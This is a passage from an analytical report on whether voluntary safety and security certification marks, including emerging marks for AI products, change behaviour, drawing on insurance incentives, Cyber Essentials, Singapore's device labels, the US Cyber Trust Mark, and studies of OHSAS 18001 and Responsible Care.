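The model assumes that investors notice when a company shows no rating and draw the right conclusion. If investors had valued unrated companies at the average of $10 million, much as Pfeuffer's participants treated unlabelled fridges as average, an unreadable rating would have raised a company's value by at most $0.26 million, and nobody would have paid $1.85 million for it. Most consumers probably don't discount unmarked products enough to support such fees, particularly when the missing mark is a new AI mark they have never heard of.

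In the model, all investors see the same report and set a single price for the company, so silence lowers its whole value. Consumers, however, can ignore a mark, and those who do will pay the same for a product with or without it. If 90% of buyers ignore the mark, only the other 10% penalize the developer for its silence.

Errors could do more damage among consumers, though. The investors in the model know how unreliable the ratings are and adjust for it, so they are right on average. A parent who mistakes a review of paperwork for a promise of safety overestimates the mark and doesn't adjust. A weak AI mark could therefore sell simply because some buyers believe it means more than it does, which doesn't happen in the model.

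The model fits best where buyers compare many products and can see which ones lack a mark. A school district might create these conditions by adding the question "Is this product certified?" to its purchasing form. Every developer that answered no would look worse, and the easiest way to answer yes might be to get a mark that requires almost no testing. The district could avoid this by naming the marks it accepts and asking what testing each one required.

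## Rewards from insurers, large buyers, governments and courts

A mark can be valuable even if most shoppers ignore it. A school district may buy only marked apps, an insurer may charge uncertified companies more, an app store may refuse to list uncertified products, and a court may treat a certificate as evidence of care. Suppose a developer would make $150,000 in profit from a few large contracts that require the mark. The premium, *P*, is at least $150,000 even if nobody else cares about the mark. With the lax test from the earlier example, which passes half of unsafe products, a $50,000 improvement pays for itself only if the premium exceeds about $111,000, so these contracts are enough to make the developer improve its product.

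These rewards don't make up for a bad test. A developer that would have to spend $80,000 to make its product safe can expect $42,500 from doing so and $55,000 from submitting the product unchanged. Powerful buyers therefore need to care about the quality of the test, and how much they care depends on what they lose when a marked product fails.

| Who rewards the mark | What it loses if a marked product does harm | How it can check the certifier |
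|---|---|---|
| Insurer | The claims it pays | Compare claims from certified and uncertified clients |
| Large buyer | Its own losses, but not always its users' | Run its own tests or ask for the assessment report |
| Retailer or platform | Refunds, some reputation, sometimes damages | Compare complaints or test samples |
| Court | Nothing | Hear expert evidence after the harm |

Insurers can judge a certifier best. A single school could use an unsafe tutoring app for years without a serious incident. At the incident rates assumed earlier, an insurer that covers apps used by a million pupils would expect 50 incidents a year if all the apps were unsafe and 10 if all were safe, so it could tell the difference within a year. But it would learn only about harms that lead to claims, and a slow loss of learning probably wouldn't lead to one.

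Retailers have weaker reasons to be strict, since they earn money on unsafe products too. A platform that lets AI agents into its users' accounts has more to lose if one is unsafe. But the platform may also sell its own agent, and could then use a rule against uncertified agents to keep out competitors.

### How fire insurers created a safety laboratory

UL Solutions, which now certifies AI products, grew out of a laboratory that fire insurers helped pay for. The Palace of Electricity at Chicago's 1893 world's fair had 100,000 light bulbs. Fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute that covered the building, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, and the city's fire insurers turned to an electrical inspector, William Henry Merrill. Two insurance associations gave him the initial funding for a laboratory, which he opened with $350 of equipment in a fire insurance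 patrol station. He signed the first test report in March 1894.

The insurers had good reason to want an honest test because they paid for fires in the buildings they insured. They could also compare losses across many buildings, whereas a homeowner could hardly judge the wiring inside a wall. But they needed agreement on what counted as safe, because the United States had several competing electrical standards. In 1896 a joint conference of national organisations sent a draft of a single standard to more than 1,200 interested parties. The resulting standard became the National Electrical Code of 1897, which the National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted in place of its own rules.

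Equipment manufacturers as well as insurers funded Merrill's early experiments, according to *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, which Scientific American's custom-media arm produced with UL. By the late 1990s UL relied on fees from the clients whose products it certified, which gave it a conflict of interest. Insurers that relied on the mark would still have had a reason to object if it became too easy to get.

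The evidence that the laboratory reduced fires is thin. Merrill described a "new and enlarged plant" in a 1914 speech, reprinted in Schulte (2012), *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, and more than 14 billion UL marks appeared on new products in 1998. These facts show that manufacturers wanted the mark, but not whether it reduced fires. Scientific American credits Merrill's work with keeping electrical fires at the fair to a minimum, but the fair came before the laboratory, and the company history gives a less flattering account of the fires there. A researcher would also have to separate the mark's effect from the effects of the new code and better wiring, which spread over the same decades. The insurers' willingness to pay suggests that the tests were useful to them, but the tests could have been useful just by identifying dangerous products, even if they didn't reduce fires.

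### Cyber Essentials and the claims gap

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme offers better data. The government launched it in 2014 to certify that organisations have five basic protections, such as firewalls and prompt security updates, against common internet attacks. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself, a senior leader signs the answers and a certifier reviews them. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year.

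Government contracts created much of the demand for Cyber Essentials certificates. Since 2014, suppliers have needed the certificate for some central government work, notably if they handle personal information. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology department (DSIT) commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting, surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders. The most common main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it, which 35% gave. Holders also reported that a third of all the contracts they had signed in the previous year required certification.

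Certifiers issued about 500 Cyber Essentials certificates in January 2017 and more than 3,500 in February 2024. In the year to June 2026 they issued 46,245, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials statistics*. Yet The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that the roughly 31,000 organisations certified in early 2024 were fewer than 1% of those eligible. About 31% of large companies had a certificate, compared with 0.2% of companies with fewer than ten staff. Very small companies are less likely to bid for contracts that require one.

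Large private buyers are now adding to the pressure. Six banks, including Barclays and Lloyds, have agreed with the National Cyber Security Centre to promote the scheme among suppliers. Companies that sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge, launched in April 2026, commit to requiring the certificate across their supply chains, according to CyberSmart's *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review* (2026).

Relying on the mark saves these buyers some work. Certificate holders who vet their own suppliers estimated that they spent 264 minutes checking the security of an uncertified supplier, 58 minutes less if the supplier had the basic certificate, and 84 minutes less if it had Cyber Essentials Plus. So even informed buyers still questioned certified suppliers, but asked them fewer questions. One large company complained that its customers' questionnaires never let it show a certificate and skip the remaining questions.

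Certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy, according to National Cyber Security Centre figures cited by DSIT. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an article by Anne W on the centre's website, gives a later figure: certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim.

A gap of this size could arise solely because careful organisations are more likely to get certified. Suppose careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 6% chance. If every certified organisation is careful and four in five uncertified ones are careless, the claim rates are 1% and 5%. The certified group's rate is 80% lower, even though certification has changed nothing. Comparing organisations with the same policy removes differences in coverage, but not differences in how careful the organisations are.

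There are signs that organisations already concerned about security were more likely to seek certification. Certificate holders rated their concern about a cyber attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the protections in place without certification. DSIT warns that they may have been overconfident, and some interviewees said certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

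Another problem with the 92% figure is that it comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. This insurance covers only £25,000, and *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a page by IASME, which runs the scheme, suggests that organisations may want to buy more. Some certified organisations might therefore claim on another policy, and others might forget that they have the free one.

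It is still reasonable to think that certification improves security somewhat. A 2015 study cited by DSIT found that the five protections dealt with 99% of the internet vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were dealt with without them. If certification leads an organisation to install a missing protection, it probably prevents some attacks, though the claims gap may be a poor guide to how many. An insurer could estimate the effect much better by comparing each organisation's claims before and after certification with those of organisations that certified later. Companies that certified only because a contract required it would be especially informative, since they had not volunteered out of concern for security.

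### Singapore's levels and compulsory floor

Cyber Essentials certifies organisations, while Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, launched in 2020, rates connected devices on four levels. The Singapore scheme is voluntary for most devices, but every home router sold in the country must reach Level 1. Level 1 requires each device to have its own default password, and the maker to keep the software updated and have a process for handling vulnerabilities.

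Routers are a good candidate for a compulsory minimum security standard because much of the harm from an insecure one falls on strangers. Attackers can take over a router and use it to flood other people's websites with traffic, and its owner may never notice. A buyer therefore has little reason to pay extra for security that mainly protects others.

The mandatory minimum for routers explains much of the scheme's early growth. By July 2022 Singapore had issued 176 labels, 148 of them at Level 1, according to the Atlantic Council (2022). Many were for routers, which had to carry a label. By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, according to the digital ministry's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (MDDI, 2026). The government will raise the minimum for routers to Level 2 by the end of 2027, adding requirements such as secure communications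 and secure storage of sensitive data.

Two Asus router models already had Level 2 labels in February, according to the public product list in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. A voluntary higher level lets a government see whether manufacturers can meet a requirement before it becomes compulsory. It also helps manufacturers that exceed the minimum requirement stand out, at least until the minimum rises to their level.

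Mutual recognition agreements with other countries make the label more valuable, even if shoppers care no more about it, because a manufacturer can spread the cost of an assessment over several markets. Singapore has such agreements with Finland, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan, according to CAICT, a Chinese research institute.

The scheme's effect on security is less clear. Singapore's officials told Cybersecurity Magazine that they track the number of labelled products, movement towards higher levels and consumer awareness. None of these measures shows whether attackers break into fewer devices. An international operation in 2025 found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers, despite the minimum requirement for routers. Some of those routers may predate the requirement, so this doesn't show that it failed. A breakdown of infections by label level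 and year of sale would be much more useful.

### Why the US Cyber Trust Mark has yet to reach shops

The United States chose a voluntary label without also setting a minimum standard that all products must meet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates wireless devices, set up the Cyber Trust Mark in 2024. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) cites a trade association's view that the programme had to be voluntary "to gain momentum". More than two years later, shoppers still can't buy a labelled product.

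The delay came mostly from problems with the programme's lead administrator rather than from shoppers or manufacturers. The FCC chose UL Solutions for the role, which included recommending standards and test procedures. In June 2025 the agency paused the programme because of UL's test sites in China and its joint venture with a Chinese firm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL stepped down in December, and in April 2026 the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, a US nonprofit that certifies connected devices.

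In October the FCC put Commissioner Olivia Trusty in charge and asked for comments on how to run the scheme. Trusty hopes to see labelled products in shops within a year, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*. The security requirements, the test methods and the length of a certificate are still unsettled. An industry committee wants five years between renewals, while the FCC bureau responsible prefers three, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The bureau is considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, security cameras and children's products. The FCC is also asking what to do when an administrator withdraws, according to Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*. Comments are due by 23 December.

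The programme also has no public money. Under the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), the label administrators must share the lead administrator's costs. They will presumably pass these costs on to manufacturers, which would make the label more expensive before its value is known.

Federal purchasing could give the mark value quickly. The White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, an executive order from June 2025, tells the officials who write procurement rules to take steps towards requiring the mark, by 4 January 2027, on consumer devices sold to the government. Mondaq's *Understanding Compliance* describes this as making the voluntary scheme compulsory for federal sales. But no product carries the mark, so agencies can't sensibly require it, and the deadline will probably pass without much effect. A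 government that wants to use its buying power to support a mark needs to finish the test before requiring the mark.

### Insurance and purchasing for AI products

AIUC already insures AI agents as well as certifying them. To see what such insurance could add to the mark's value, suppose an unsafe agent causes an average of $60,000 a year in claims and a safe one $10,000. Suppose also that half of all agents are safe, all agents apply for the mark, and the test passes 95% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. Marked agents then cost the insurer an average of $22,000 a year and unmarked ones about $56,700. If the insurer charges each group its average cost, the mark saves its holder about $34,700 a year.

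The insurance discount could be enough to change what a developer does. In the earlier example, when 10% of buyers responded to the mark, the mark was worth $50,000 and the maker of an unsafe product did not apply. With the discount, the mark is worth about $84,700. The developer can then expect about $10,400 from improving its product and applying, and $5,400 from applying without improving.

An insurer that also certifies has a reason to be strict. In this example, if it certifies an unsafe agent and charges it the price for a safe one, it loses $50,000 a year, far more than the $5,000 profit assumed earlier for a yearly audit. This incentive holds only if the insurer keeps the risk. If it transfers 95% of the risk to other insurers, its loss falls to $2,500 a year, and it may be better off being lenient to keep clients. Buyers of AIUC-1-certified agents should therefore ask who pays the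 claims.

An insurer's incentive to pay for safety tests also depends on how much the policy covers. If the limit is $1 million, the insurer loses no more from a $1 billion disaster than from a $1 million accident, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at disasters. Insurance could therefore make a certifier careful about wrong refunds and leaked data but not about the worst misuse. It can also make developers more careless, because someone else pays for the harm, unless the premium rises when the product becomes less safe.

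Truyo (2026), a company that helps others manage AI risks, advertises up to $1 million in protection for customers who qualify under its warranty certification programme. This resembles the warranty Grossman describes, which a seller offers when it can't prove a product's quality. Such a guarantee is credible to the extent that it covers likely failures and makes the certifier pay when the certificate was wrong, but with many exclusions it would mainly be advertising.

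Large buyers, such as the school districts that plan to use Digital Promise's badge, are the other likely source of demand. A company that uses an AI agent to issue refunds pays for the agent's mistakes, so it has good reason to ask what the certifier tested. A district that buys a tutoring app bears less of the loss if the app slowly harms pupils' learning, and its purchasing staff may care more about having a document on file than about what was tested.

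A certificate can also pay for itself by reducing paperwork. One Cyber Essentials holder said a security questionnaire could take up to four hours. Suppose an AI developer answers 200 four-hour questionnaires a year, a certificate cuts the work by a quarter, and staff time costs $100 an hour. The developer would save $20,000 a year, enough to cover the fee in the earlier examples, whether or not its product is safe. Rapid uptake among companies that sell to businesses would therefore be weak evidence that the mark improves safety.

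A management-system certificate does not guarantee that a supplier has basic protections in place. In the Cyber Essentials survey, 42% of the 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic protections. ISO 27001 is the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer that needs a particular safeguard should name it in the contract and ask for the test result.

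### Whether certified developers should get a liability shield

Governments can reward certification without spending money by limiting the damages certified companies must pay. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified AI developers protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. The FCC also decided against a "safe harbor" for makers of devices with the Cyber Trust Mark. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, warns manufacturers to weigh the marketing advantage against the legal risk of making security claims.

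The argument for a legal shield is that companies won't pay for a mark and open their products to inspection unless they get something in return. A new mark brings them little extra business from buyers, so legal protection could attract enough applicants to start the scheme.

But a shield is worth most to the companies that expect to be sued. Suppose an unsafe product leads to $70,000 in damages on average and a safe one to $10,000, certification protects the maker from all of these damages, and buyers ignore the mark. If the test passes 95% of safe products and half of unsafe ones, the shield saves the maker of a safe product $9,500 on average and the maker of an unsafe one $35,000. With a $20,000 fee, only the maker of the unsafe product gains by applying. The shield is worth more to makers of unsafe products unless the test passes fewer than about 14% of those products.

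A mark with a weak test can be worse than no mark. Without a mark, a developer would spend $50,000 on making its product safe to avoid $60,000 in damages. The table shows the developer's expected costs once it can apply for the shield.

| False pass rate (β) | Improve, don't apply | Improve and apply | Apply without improving | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $60,000 | $70,500 | $83,000 | Improves, skips the mark |
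| 0.30 | $60,000 | $70,500 | $69,000 | Improves, skips the mark |
| 0.50 | $60,000 | $70,500 | $55,000 | Applies with the unsafe product |

In the last row, the shield does increase uptake, but by giving a developer a reason to leave its product unsafe. The product then causes more accidents, and the people it injures can't recover damages from the developer. If certification only halved the damages, applying with the unsafe product would cost $72,500, and the developer would improve it instead. A limited shield does less harm but gives companies less reason to apply.

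The best argument for a shield is that companies fear rare, enormous judgments more than these averages suggest. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 million judgment costs $10,000 on average, but a small developer might pay $20,000 to avoid it because the judgment could bankrupt them. Insurance can remove the same risk, though, and still leave someone to pay the injured person's claim. A shield makes more sense where insurers won't offer cover at a reasonable price, but even there the state could cap damages instead of abolishing them.

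If a legislature offers certified developers a liability shield, it should cover only the hazards and product version that the certifier tested. A developer that hid a known fault should lose the protection. The certifier could also be liable for careless tests, which would give it a reason to refuse doubtful products. Courts would then provide some check on certifiers, but only after someone had been hurt and could afford to sue.

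### When a voluntary mark becomes compulsory in practice

No law forces most British companies to get Cyber Essentials, but a company that depends on government contracts may have no real choice. The same could soon be true for manufacturers that sell connected devices to US agencies. One way to judge whether a mark is still voluntary is by how much business a company with a safe product could keep without it. A company that would lose a tenth of its sales can still refuse a mark it thinks is useless, but it can't if insurers, app stores and most large customers all demand the same certificate.

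This kind of pressure reaches companies that would never volunteer, including some with the least safe products. It also makes improving safety profitable for companies whose customers ignore it.

A certifier's mistakes do more harm, however, when its mark is compulsory. A test that wrongly fails 5% of safe products deprives their makers of a marketing advantage under a voluntary scheme, but under a compulsory one it can shut them out of the market. A $20,000 fee that a large developer can easily afford may put a small one out of business. The scheme's owner also no longer has to persuade anyone that its standard is worth meeting, and if the owner is a private company, it can raise its fees much as a monopolist would.

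Large buyers can avoid some of this by asking for specific evidence instead of a particular mark. A school district could require evidence that a tutoring app's filter works throughout long conversations, and accept it from any competent, independent laboratory. Small developers could get help with the fee and a quick way to appeal a refusal. If a government decides that every product must meet the standard, it could put that requirement in law, as Singapore did for routers. The public could then see who set the requirement and challenge it.

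## What workplace and chemical-industry schemes did to accidents and pollution

Organisations with Cyber Essentials may make fewer insurance claims more because organisations with better security choose to get certified than because certification improves their security. Researchers who study factory injuries and chemical plants face the same problem, but they often have records of each site from before it joined a scheme.

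### How researchers separate sorting from improvement

Suppose one group of factories gets certified and a similar group never does. The table shows the average number of injuries per factory in a year.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that certify | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Similar factories that don't | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Certified factories end up with three fewer injuries than the others, but they already had two fewer before anyone certified. This earlier gap is the sorting effect. Injuries also fell by one at the factories that never certified, perhaps because machines got safer everywhere. Subtracting that drop from the drop of two at certified factories gives the improvement effect, (6 − 8) − (9 − 10) = −1, or one fewer injury per factory. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

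The method assumes that, without certification, the certified factories would have improved only as much as the uncertified ones. To make this more plausible, researchers match each certified factory with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past safety record. Matching can't account for differences that nobody recorded. If a new manager who cares about safety replaces the old machines and also applies for a certificate, injuries will fall after certification even if the certificate had no effect.

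The timing of certification can also mislead researchers. A factory that applies after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, with or without certification. A factory that spends two years preparing for its first audit may make most of its improvements before it is certified, so a study that starts at the certification date will miss them.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

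OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it set requirements for an organization's management system, so a site with a poor injury record could still get a certificate.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied US sites certified to OHSAS 18001, using injury data from 1995 to 2016. Ten certifiers supplied details of just over 1,300 certifications, according to the guest on *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast by the certifier LRQA about an earlier version of the study. The injury figures came from a mandatory government survey sent to nearly 230,000 establishments a year. The survey covers only a sample of workplaces, which may be why the researchers could analyse only about 300 certified sites, a figure given in BSI's *Management standards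 and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. They matched each certified site with a similar uncertified one and compared the two for several years before and after certification.

Safer sites were more likely to certify, even though the standard had no requirement on injury rates. In the earlier version, each additional injury or illness case cut the odds that a site would certify within two years by 21%, and each case that involved lost working time cut them by 36%. A buyer could therefore reasonably take the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace.

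Certified sites also improved. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. LRQA reports that the evidence on the most severe injuries was less precise. The study is the best evidence that a management-system certificate can make a workplace safer, because it uses injury data from before and after certification rather than managers' opinions. The sites that certified may have been about to improve anyway.

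A larger Danish study found no such improvement. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 similar ones that didn't, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. Total reportable accidents didn't fall relative to the other workplaces either.

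Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the early gap. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to get certified, or workplaces may have become safer while they prepared for certification. If the second explanation is right, certification did reduce accidents, but before the study's starting point. The US researchers looked several years back, so their data may include more of the preparation period.

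The Danish study also makes a large fall in risk after certification unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one of 10%. Each of its two estimates has a margin of error of about 13% either way. If the errors are independent, the change between the estimates could be anything from an 18% fall in risk to an 18% rise.

A Canadian study suggests that the effect varies by type of workplace. Shortly before the pandemic, Ontario's workplace insurance board launched a voluntary programme for safety management systems. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms and similar non-participants for 48 months. Injuries that led to lost working time, excluding COVID-19 claims, fell by 19% in manufacturing and by 8% at larger firms, relative to non-participants. The study found no clear reduction for construction, healthcare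 or small firms. Firms that had progressed through the programme did 9% better than their comparison group, but they had chosen to join and continue, so they may have been unusually motivated.

Some workplaces may pass certification audits while doing little beyond the paperwork. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found that certified workplaces reported more safety work on average than uncertified ones, but a small group of certified workplaces reported considerably less.

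The organisations that sell or oversee certificates tend to describe the evidence more confidently. BSI writes that the US study was able to "conclusively prove" that such a standard benefits an organisation as a whole, although the study measured only injuries and illnesses. Accredia (2024), Italy's accreditation body, compared about 26,000 certified companies with a corresponding set of uncertified ones and called certification a significant factor in reducing risk. Unless such a comparison also follows companies from before they certified, it cannot show whether certification made them safer or safer companies were more likely to certify.

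### The dispute over Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies had to adopt the programme to belong to the association. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but they didn't require companies to cut emissions by a specific amount. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

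King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996 to test the programme. US law required the facilities to report these emissions. King and Lenox weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

On that measure, members polluted more than other companies, whereas OHSAS 18001 attracted sites that were already safer. Dirtier companies may have had more to gain from the programme's reputation, and its rules did not exclude them.

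Members didn't clean up faster either. In one analysis, they improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant. The second analysis accounts better for lasting differences between companies, but it relies only on the few that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from membership, but weaker evidence that membership did harm.

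The programme might still have reduced pollution at companies outside it. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefit. Other changes around 1990 could also explain the faster improvement.

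The programme did seem to help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up its programme. That would give companies a good reason to pay for membership even if accidents stayed just as common.

A later study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), did find fewer accidents. It examined 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, according to the slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* A simple comparison would have made the programme look harmful, because members had more of these accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12.

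Because members had more dangerous plants, the researchers looked for something that pushed companies to join without affecting accidents in any other way, which economists call an instrument. They used a rule that forced plants to cut certain hazardous air pollutants. A company that emitted mostly these pollutants had to reduce them anyway, so the programme's promise to cut pollution cost it little extra, which made it more likely to join. The researchers argue that the rule had no direct effect on accidents, because equipment that cleans the air leaving a plant doesn't stop a worker from falling or a tank from exploding. The argument fails if companies also made their plants safer while installing this equipment.

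By this method, membership prevented an estimated 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66. Over the whole period, the larger estimate would mean about 237 prevented accidents at members' plants and the smaller one about 52, compared with about 126 that happened.

The larger estimate depends on the instrument being valid, and its size gives some reason for doubt. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-members. It is also statistically significant only at the 10% level. The smaller estimate is more plausible in size, but matching can't account for dangers that the data don't record. Both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction remains uncertain.

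The same researchers, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, concluded that joining worsened plants' environmental performance. Their 2013 paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to study 3,278 plants over the same years. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes, since membership may have reduced accidents without reducing emissions.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a reasonable explanation. A company can prevent some accidents cheaply by getting its managers to pay attention, and it then saves on insurance and liability. But it often has to rebuild part of a plant to cut pollution, and it gains little from this if the law doesn't restrict the pollutant. A weak scheme may therefore be enough to change a company's decision about accidents but not about pollution.

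### What outside audits added after 2005

Responsible Care began without outside checks, which makes it useful for studying what audits add. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, but these were not audits. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group phoned members' facilities two years later to ask about their safety and environmental policies. The programme required members to make these policies public, but only 25% of the facilities were willing and able to share them.

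From 2005 every member had to get certification from an independent, accredited auditor and renew it every three years. Researchers could compare members with non-members before and after the change. This is a better test than studying the decision to join, because the requirement applied to all members at once, including those that would never have volunteered for an audit.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), the published version of their study. They found no statistically significant effect of certification on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado made the same comparison for emissions in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013). Emissions fell at both members' and non-members'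 plants, but certification didn't noticeably speed up the fall at members' plants. The 2019 published version, which covers 821 plants, reached the same conclusion.

| Study | Outcome | Years | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Toxic emissions | 1987–1996 | Membership | No faster improvement |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Pollution | 1988–2001 | Membership | Worse among members |
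| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Serious accidents | 1988–2001 | Membership | 0.66 or 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants |
| Li and colleagues | Accidents | 1996–2010 | Outside certification | No significant effect |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Emissions to air | 1995–2010 | Outside certification | No significant effect |

Certification may have made so little difference because the auditors had no emissions limit to enforce. They checked that a company had a management system and could show progress, so a company could pass while polluting more than its competitors.

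The programme may also have had little left to add, because the law came to require non-members to do most of what members had promised. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to a source that Vidovic and colleagues cite. In their 2014 paper, Li and colleagues found that members did not do significantly better than non-members on accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

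Serious accidents are also so rare that researchers can easily miss a real effect. The study covering 1988 to 2001 included 304 accidents, about 126 at members' plants and 178 elsewhere. Even if companies had joined at random, a 15% difference in accident rates would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

The association still points to progress, and more than 150 companies took part in 2023. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* reports that injury rates and certain emissions have fallen. But emissions also fell at non-members' plants in earlier decades, so a fall among members doesn't by itself show that the programme caused it.

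### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, has a somewhat better record. Vidovic and colleagues single out two studies that compared certified and uncertified facilities over time, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006). Both found that certified facilities cut their pollution more. King and colleagues (2005), however, found no link between certification and lower emissions. Russo (2009) found that early adopters had lower emissions and that a facility's emissions fell the longer it held the certificate.

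Audits helped in two of these studies but not in Responsible Care, even though it modelled its audits on ISO 14001. The studies measured different things, however. A company that certifies to ISO 14001 may be setting up a full management system for the first time, while members of Responsible Care had followed its codes for years and added only the audit. The results are consistent with most of the benefit coming from setting up the system. If early adopters gain the most, studies of a scheme's first years will also overstate the benefit to later applicants.

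### Which features accompany improvement

Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, to discipline their members, and check compliance impartially, often through third parties. The strongest example is the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the scholar Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The threat of closure may not fully explain the lower risk, because the industry also had few companies and little competition.

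Responsible Care's record after 2005 suggests that outside audits achieve little by themselves when members face no serious threat of expulsion and no required level of performance. The successful reform in Gujarat combined better audits with a regulator that could punish polluters. OHSAS 18001 didn't require any particular injury rate either, but US sites still seem to have improved. Employers may have needed less pressure to reduce injuries, since injuries disrupt their work and can raise their insurance costs.

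No study varied audits, expulsion and required performance separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. The successful schemes had good records, but this doesn't show that recording outcomes makes a scheme work, because researchers can detect success or failure only where someone keeps records.

The 20% fall in injuries doesn't carry over to AI either. It is an average for sites that mostly chose to certify, and a company that certifies only because a customer insists may do the minimum. The people hurt were also the company's own workers, whose injuries it could hardly overlook, whereas the maker of a tutoring app may never hear about a pupil the app harmed.

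### Records that a study of AI developers would need

To run a similar study on AI developers with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, researchers would need certifiers to share the names of their clients and the date and scope of each certificate. They would also need the date each company first contacted the certifier, to separate improvements made during preparation from differences that already existed. The data would have to cover refusals and withdrawals too, because a study of only the companies that passed and kept the certificate would make certification look better than it is.

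Incident records would be harder to get. Certified and uncertified developers would need to have the same legal duty to report incidents, using the same definition, starting years before certification. If only certified companies kept careful records, certification could appear to cause incidents. Each record would need to name the product and version, and developers would have to report how many people used it, since a popular app will have more incidents than an obscure one.

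Even perfect records might contain too few serious incidents to show whether certification works. Suppose tutoring apps cause three such incidents a year per 100,000 pupils, and certification cuts that by 20%. A study with equal numbers of pupils on certified and uncertified apps, before and after certification, would need about 2,500 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. That means following nearly 90 million pupils for a year.

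Test results would be much quicker to collect. If an app gives a harmful answer in one test conversation out of 1,000, researchers could get the same precision from about 2.7 million conversations, which software can conduct. They would have to spread these over many apps, because a few apps could improve or get worse for reasons unrelated to certification. They would also need questions that the certifier doesn't use, or they might only measure how well developers had prepared for the certifier's test.

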